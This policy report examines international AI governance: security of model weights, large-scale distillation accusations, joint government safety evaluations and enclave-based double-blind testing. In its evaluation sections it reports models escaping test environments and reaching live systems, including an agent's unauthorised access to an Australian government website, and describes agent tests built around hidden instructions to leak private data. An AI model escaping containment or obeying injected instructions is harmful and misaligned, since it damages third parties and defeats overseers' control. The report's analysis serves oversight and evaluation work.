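| Joint laboratory that replaces all three with a smaller staff | 500 | 53% |
| Joint laboratory that keeps everybody | 1,500 | 89% |
| Joint laboratory that restricts access, with everyone at double risk | 50 | 10% |

On these assumptions, a laboratory with staff from several countries is more likely to leak, but the number of people with access matters more than their nationalities. A merger helps only if the old laboratories close and far fewer people have access afterwards. A European laboratory that operated beside the American companies would add another site that could leak.

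The table probably makes the joint laboratory look safer than it is. Foreign intelligence services choose whom to approach, so the chances aren't independent. If there were only one laboratory worth spying on, they would all concentrate on it. A leak there would also expose more, since the members would have pooled their secrets.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, are authorised to access them. Others thought so strict a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. Structured access could narrow the disagreement by letting most researchers use the model without access to its weights. The laboratory might then employ 500 researchers, with only 50 people able to take the weights. It would still have to trust its suppliers, which can also be a source of leaks. A. Q. Khan got into the centrifuge programme through a subcontractor.

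### Know-how that leaves with the staff

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. The 20 experts consulted for it rated spying through people as the biggest threat. Employees may accidentally give something away in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts thought even amateur attackers could exploit former employees.

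Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Larger pieces of know-how, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are safer because nobody can memorise them.

Leaked methods matter a great deal because better methods can substitute for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much compute to get the same result. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards. Using the method takes chips, data and good engineers, so it is much more useful to a country with its own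 AI industry than to one without.

Some methods also lose their value quickly, because other developers find them independently or come up with something better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a method's advantage can last from weeks to years. A joint laboratory could therefore move departing staff to less sensitive work for their last six months. This would delay the loss of short-lived secrets but do little to protect an idea that stays valuable for a decade.

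Member countries will usually want their scientists to come home with new skills, and may have joined for that reason. A joint laboratory should probably assume that whatever a country's scientists learn there, its government can learn too. Keeping know-how from non-members is more realistic, but it depends on every member enforcing secrecy after its scientists return. A treaty cannot undo the leak if a government secretly encourages a former employee to share what they know.

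### Clearances and closed compartments

A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that somebody may see secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for cleared staff, or an equivalent check, for particular insights at their highest level. In a joint laboratory, each country could best investigate its own citizens, since it has their records. But a government has no reason to screen out a scientist who will report back to it, because that person is loyal by its own standards.

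The members could ask the host to clear all staff instead. The host would then have a veto over the other members' staff, and would have trouble checking people who had spent their lives abroad. Members could also vet one another's candidates through a joint panel, but they would have to share personal files that intelligence services prefer to keep to themselves.

Dividing the secrets among separate teams, as Brundage suggested, limits the damage when vetting fails. If our laboratory of 500 people splits into ten teams of 50 that share nothing sensitive, it still has a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year, but any one team has only a 5% chance, and a single spy gets only a tenth of the secrets.

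Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the divisions become stricter at each level. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. The third level has formal compartments with separate confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and employees must accept strict travel policies and report certain relationships. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff can no longer work remotely on the protected methods and may have to live on site.

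These rules would be hard on any laboratory, and harder on a multinational one. A travel ban would be unpleasant for an American working in America, but it could stop a Japanese colleague from going home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on training data may need to know how the model's design has changed, and a safety researcher may need to know about both. The experts mostly accepted that the strictest measures are effective but expensive. They disagreed over whether the measures were worth it in particular organisations.

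Compartments work well against one disloyal employee, but in a joint body a member government may have a scientist in every team. It could question all of them when they came home and combine what they knew. The only sure way to prevent this is to keep that country's scientists out of some parts of the work, much as Urenco's owners kept the centrifuge design from France.

Scientists who can't see part of the work can't help improve it or check that it is safe. Their government also has to pay for research it can't check. A country might still accept these drawbacks if it mainly wanted to use the finished model, and the laboratory could reduce them by sharing all safety findings and any methods that competitors already know. But if most members are excluded from most of the important work, the laboratory is close to being a national project that other countries help fund.

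### Distillation by people with permission

A member that can't enter the laboratory may still learn a lot from its model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) recounts that people have suspected Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale since DeepSeek's rapid progress in 2025. The complaints became much more specific in February 2026, when, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Just Security adds that Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

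Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

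Later claims were larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Distillation is also one of seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). There the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and accused at least six other Chinese laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). (The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures don't add up to a total.)

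On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency joined the accusations, naming six Chinese companies and saying that the campaigns went back to at least late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

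China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' claims as baseless the next day. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, since American companies have reported distilling Chinese models. It called the geographic restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair, in the longer statement that appears in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

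The ministry has a point about distillation. Anthropic calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and objects to competitors using it without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, generated early training data with several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The cases aren't quite alike, though, because Kimi's weights are public, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

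Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Nobody has independently published the account records or training data that could settle the matter. The accusers also have an interest in the dispute because they compete with the Chinese companies, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Still, the claims are detailed and come from several companies, so large-scale collection probably happened. How much it improved the Chinese models is much less clear.

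Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. IBTimes UK repeats a report from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though no public evidence confirms this. Distillers can also get around the safeguards by buying records of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts.

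A joint body would find distillation harder to stop than Anthropic does, because its members wouldn't need fake accounts. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges come to about 1.6 million a day. A member country with a million civil servants who each asked two questions a day would exceed that through ordinary use. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't separate distillation from ordinary use either, because in both cases the data would leave as permitted replies. If the average reply had 1,000 words, 151 million of them would total about 0.9 terabytes, nearly as much as the weights in the earlier example.

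The body could hide the model's written reasoning, which distillers particularly want, and look for large numbers of similar questions. It could suspend a company it caught distilling, but suspending a member state that helped to pay for the model would cause a diplomatic dispute, especially if the treaty didn't say whether distillation was allowed. The United States and China already disagree about that, so a body that included both would need to settle it before giving anyone access. It could let members distil the model for a fee and accept that they would copy some of its abilities. A ban would be hard to enforce, because a member could save the answers it got from normal use and train on them later in its own data centre.

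## What have joint AI evaluations done so far?

Governments have made more progress on joint testing than on joint development. Since November 2024, a network of government testing institutes has run three exercises, and two of its members jointly ran another in 2026. The testers worked mostly with public models and public questions, so none of the exercises required them to solve the security problems of a joint laboratory.

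### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. The Network has no laboratory. The institute that leads an exercise uses its own staff and software.

In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The American institute, CAISI, had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not participate in the next two, though testers in the third still used CAISI's software to run one set of cybersecurity tasks.

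| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages |
| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Two with public weights | Safety in ten languages |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | One closed, three with public weights | Agents: fraud, leaks and hacking |
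| Singapore and South Korea, June 2026 | Both | Three agents | Leaks of data during 12 everyday tasks |

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Network's exercises as a way to refine testing methods. The second exercise looked at whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

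### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise was the largest, and it tested agents, which are AI systems that can plan a task and use tools such as email to carry it out. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that the aim was to learn how to test agents and that the scores were secondary. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader.)

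Some of Singapore's tasks were malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed only if it refused. Others were innocent but carried a risk. For example, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, or post a batch of tweets that included a password. The agents used simulated tools so that their actions would not affect the real world.

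The institutes took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. They ended up with 156 tasks and 132 tools in English, which they translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks because changing a name in one place could break the code elsewhere. The examples also had to make sense locally, so the Kenyan phone company Safaricom became Airtel in the Hindi version.

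Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other institutes, each of which scored the results for one to three languages. Model A, a large model with closed weights, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B, a smaller model with public weights, passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. In the second exercise, which tested conversation, the best results were around 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. All of these scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, and the lessons about method have stayed more relevant.

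An agent can pass a safety test because it is incompetent. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results concluded that the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions and using the translated tools in Farsi, not more cautious. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

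### Would another country get the same score?

Members of a joint evaluation body would need to know how far they can rely on one another's results. The most direct way to find out is for several institutes to run the same test and publish their scores side by side. The third exercise did not do this. Singapore ran the main language tests alone. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity evaluations from a common starting point to keep their set-ups consistent, but the main text of the report doesn't compare their starting scores.

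The exercise revealed several reasons why careful testers might disagree. They had different ideas about what was safe. For example, an agent that sends somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name may have leaked the data or simply done its job. Some testers were also quicker than others to mark a result as impossible to classify. Canada's part of the report gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's part gives it as 60%, with no explanation. Leaving eight unclassifiable results out of the total would explain the gap, but this is a guess.

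Two other AI models judged the same transcripts. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human testers on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, they classified a task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money from stolen accounts. They disagreed with the humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an international body would still need people who speak these languages.

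The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

The cybersecurity testers studied the settings more closely, changing one at a time. They gave two models with public weights, Model E and Model F, 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another called Intercode, with ten attempts at each. When they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive to temperature. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models.) Two institutes that chose different temperatures could therefore agree about one model and disagree about the other.

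Faults in the test environment were another problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the agent couldn't download a file that anybody with a web browser could get, so it might have succeeded at an institute with different network settings. Another puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

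Other choices made little difference. Extra instructions to reason step by step didn't help, and the agents usually found a way around the removal of a single tool. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks.

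Two governments can report different scores for the same model without either being careless or dishonest, because they may have used different settings or scoring rules. A joint body would have to rule this out before treating a disagreement as a sign of bad faith.

### Two countries, two test environments

Singapore and South Korea made some progress towards a direct comparison in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the two institutes agreed on 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, and then built separate environments for them. They deliberately kept the differences between the environments to see whether these affected the findings. For example, the agent in the Korean version used a tool to ask a simulated user questions, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the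 simulated user.

None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished a task but read records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people. This is only a weak test of whether the environments give matching results, because an agent could fail different tasks in each one and the overall finding would be the same.

The scoring was better than in the earlier exercise. The institutes measured correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task. They asked specific questions, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a password that programs use), rather than vague ones about "sensitive information". They also counted how often an agent never reached the risky step, so that an agent wouldn't look safe just because it broke down early. This deals with much of the problem the Canadians had found in Farsi.

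### British and American tests before release

The British and American institutes have worked together to test models that companies were about to release. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings together. The companies received assessments from both institutes but still decided whether to release the models.

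AI developers also decided whom to ask to test their models. Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of the Mythos 5.1 tests, and the institute had no power to insist on being included.

### What the testers managed without

The Network's exercises didn't require any company to hand over secret weights. Most of the models were free to download, and the testers could use Model A without having a copy of it. Nearly all the tasks came from public benchmarks, so the exercises didn't need secret questions either. Nobody had the power to stop a release, and the reports on the last two exercises don't name the models.

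This made cooperation much easier, because no company risked a product launch and no government had to reveal what it knows about biological weapons. But a body that checked dangerous new models would need secret test questions and early access to the models, and would have to protect both. The exercises are good evidence that technical staff from nine members can divide up a complicated job. They did not show whether the members' governments would share classified tests or let a foreign institute delay a company's launch.

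### Who answers for a test that goes wrong?

A model that can attack computers may attack the wrong ones during a test. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments and in some cases reached live systems.

One of the victims, Australia, was a member of the Network. On 23 September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government website that publishes health statistics. His government later called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman. On 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator that would require frontier AI companies operating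 in Australia to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation, but it did not publish a draft law or a starting date.

OpenAI was responsible for containing its own agent, but Australia, which suffered the break-in, had no say over the precautions. A joint evaluation could make responsibility harder to assign. Suppose British testers run an American company's model in a data centre in Singapore, and it breaks into a ministry in Kenya. The testers, the company and the data centre's operator could all blame one another. The members would do better to name one of these parties as responsible in advance, preferably whichever controls the network connection and can cut it. That party would also need staff on duty. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

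The Network's third exercise mostly avoided this risk by using simulated tools. Singapore and South Korea also kept most of their tools on local machines, but they connected their agents to a real workspace on Slack, a messaging service, because it was hard to copy. Actual users could see anything an agent posted there. The stakes were low, but more realistic tests are harder to contain.

### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

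Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent testing body on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wants the United States to set it up and model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of its funding. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

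It would operate in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier".
2. Developers of these models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It works with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security.
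4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis would give the testers at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

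The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all reacted warmly. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares the plan with those of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three want independent tests before release and American leadership, but they disagree about who should have the final say:

| Proposal | Form | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
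| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under US government oversight | Voluntary at first, then a condition of entering the US market |
| Amodei | US federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation | Can block a release outright |
| Altman | US-led international forum, like the IAEA | Uses access to models and markets as leverage |

Large companies can afford demanding certification more easily than start-ups can, and critics cited by The Next Web fear that the rules would entrench the biggest laboratories. Industry funding is another concern. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An independent board majority may not be enough to prevent the same problem, because its members' interests can change. Nguyen and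 colleagues propose that only neutral funders pay for defining "safe", while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

They also think that companies should not be able to withdraw access when they dislike the results. At present, outside testers get access to one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would tie several years of funding and access together in one agreement, which would include models that companies use only internally. (Amodei has proposed placing evaluators permanently inside the companies.)

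The plan has a bigger gap concerning China. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, including those with public weights, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Barring them from the American market would put pressure on companies that want to sell there, but little on those that publish their weights for anybody to download.

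### The companies' own Standards Authority

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese article on the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

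OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

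The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should keep their existing safety promises. Nobody had said how it would enforce any of this. The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add tests of their own, but they hadn't settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

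Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that the Authority wasn't expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, though its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would then start by evaluating its own founders, without at least one large competitor.

Competition law could be an obstacle. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that the leading companies can coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

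By early December, the companies had firmer deadlines under a separate voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. Some companies may therefore choose their auditors before the Authority exists and can certify auditors.

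Both the Authority and Hassabis's body would begin as American institutions, one founded by companies and the other by the US government. Hassabis hopes his would lead to shared international standards, but his essay doesn't propose a seat or a vote for other governments. The reports on the Authority don't mention any role for them.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start. A seat would let a country such as Britain or Japan argue about the standards and hear the results, but it would still have to rely on the American testers' findings unless its own institute could also test the models.

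## Can a model be tested without its owner or its testers giving up secrets?

When a government's institute wants to test a foreign company's model, one of them usually has to risk its secrets. The company can read any questions the institute sends through the model's ordinary interface. If the company instead hands over the weights, it can never be sure of getting every copy back. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep its questions private.

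Companies often promise not to store the test questions, but a promise doesn't prevent accidents. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A promise also doesn't help when the questions are classified.

There are three main ways around the problem:

| Method | What the owner learns | What the tester learns | What they must trust | Main cost |
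|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave: a sealed part of a chip runs the test | The result, if both agree to share it | The result, but not the weights | The chip's maker, the cloud provider and the software | Agreeing on the software; fitting large models inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof: the owner proves a score mathematically | The questions | The score, but not the weights | The mathematics and the program that applies it | A great deal of extra computing |
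| Supervised visit: testers work in the owner's offices | Much of what the testers do | Whatever the owner agrees to show | Each other | Staff time and long negotiations |

### How a secure enclave works

Chip makers designed enclaves to keep data secret even from whoever owns the computer. The maker burns unique secret numbers into each chip. Every time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who removed the memory would get only scrambled data.

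Encryption doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the data to someone else. The chip therefore also computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It signs the hash with a key derived from its secret numbers, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Each party compares the hash with that of the program it agreed to. If the program's source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild the program and check that its hash matches.

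Both parties may also want to hide some of their code, because the company's program for running the model and the tester's program for marking the answers can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave.

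### One secret test from start to finish

Suppose Singapore's institute has 1,000 secret questions about poisons, and a company agrees to let it test a model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go like this:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The institute prepares its questions and marking code.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
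3. Both ask for the attestation and check the hash.
4. If necessary, they exchange fakes, such as a toy model and some made-up questions, so that each can check that its code works with the other's.
5. Each encrypts its real material and sends it into the enclave.
6. Each reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down. The memory key disappears with it.

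Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to 37 of the 1,000 questions. If the two sides agreed that only the total may leave the enclave, the company hasn't seen any questions and the institute hasn't seen any weights. A whole number between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a terabyte of weights.

With only a total, though, the company wouldn't know which kinds of question its safeguards had missed, and it couldn't dispute the marking. The institute would have to rely on automatic marking, and in the International Network's third exercise the AI judges' marks differed from those of human testers on at least 15% of tasks. The enclave could instead send the answers to the institute for people to mark. The institute would then have 1,000 samples of the model's output, far too few for the kind of distillation that Anthropic complains about.

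### What the enclave pilots showed

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such tests, first tried the idea in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was a rehearsal using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The testers could see the model's design, which a developer of a secret model would want to hide.

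In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence only about the method.

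The pilot's results have a large weakness even as evidence about the method. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to cheat a customer. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model being tested, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also kept some of its code for running the model closed, because removing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, but it makes their phrase "cryptographic guarantees" too strong for this pilot. The enclave made an accidental leak much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat on purpose.

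Two rival governments would find that kind of trust harder. The pilot's chips came from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, and a Chinese developer might fear that the US government could obtain their keys. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. Adding makers increases confidence in the score, but it also makes a leak more likely, because every chip in the test holds both parties' secrets and one faulty chip is enough to leak them.

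Schnabl and colleagues also measured the cost of a very basic enclave, one without a graphics processor. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. If the 1,000 questions about poisons each needed an answer of 1,000 tokens, the enclave would take more than six days and the graphics chip less than an hour and a half. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics chip $0.12, which is 48 times less. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 seems to leave out the cost of the enclave itself.)

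Most of that penalty came from the missing graphics processor. Nvidia puts the slowdown on its H100 enclaves at less than 5%, but Schnabl and colleagues thought a production version with graphics processors might cost about five times as much as ordinary use.

Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 1.05 trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 14 H100s just to hold the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verification, says current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the largest models and give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Trask and colleagues' next step is to link many enclaves together, but the timing of messages between the chips could reveal something about the model's design.

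The American institute is now working on the method too. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### Proving a score without showing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the tester doesn't have to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes the basic scheme. The owner publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that hash gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

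Somebody can check a huge calculation without repeating it, and a method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 gives some idea of how. Running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Suppose somebody claims that table A times table B equals table C. A checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications, while the standard way of computing A × B takes a trillion. If C is wrong, each check exposes the error at least half the time, so the error has less than one chance in a million of surviving 20 checks. Zero-knowledge systems make broadly similar random checks on numbers that the owner has fixed in advance but keeps hidden.

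Checking a proof takes little computation, but the owner has to produce it, which has usually taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. The 2024 scheme only handled models up to the size of small language models. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report rapid progress in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, and according to the AViD summary, real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

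Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would hide only the owner's secret, because the owner has to see the tester's questions to run the model on them. The tester could keep the owner from training that model on the questions by withholding them until the owner had published the model's hash. But the owner could still train its next model on them, so each set of questions would work only once. A government couldn't use classified questions at all. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit public tests between countries that don't trust each other's chips.

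### What warhead inspectors did about rigged machines

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Before a country dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to know that a sealed container holds a real one, since the country could destroy a fake and keep the weapon. But the radiation measurements that identify a warhead also reveal its design.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from an object, and a computer sealed in with it compares the readings with agreed limits. It might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds a certain amount. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

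Each side had reason to distrust a machine built by the other. The owner of the warhead feared that the machine might contain a hidden memory or transmitter. The inspector feared that it might show green for any object, perhaps when somebody pressed a concealed switch.

The standard way to inspect a warhead without revealing its secrets is for the owner and the inspector to design a simple measuring machine together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes another home to take apart. The copy that measured the warhead stays with the owner, because it may still hold secret data. If the owner rigged one copy out of ten, the inspector would have only a 10% chance of using it for the measurement, and if the owner rigged all ten, the inspector would probably find the fault in the copy taken home.

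Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. If the inspector could reset the mass limit after each reading, ten readings would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits beforehand. An AI developer should likewise cap the number of tests an institute may run, even if each test returns only a total.

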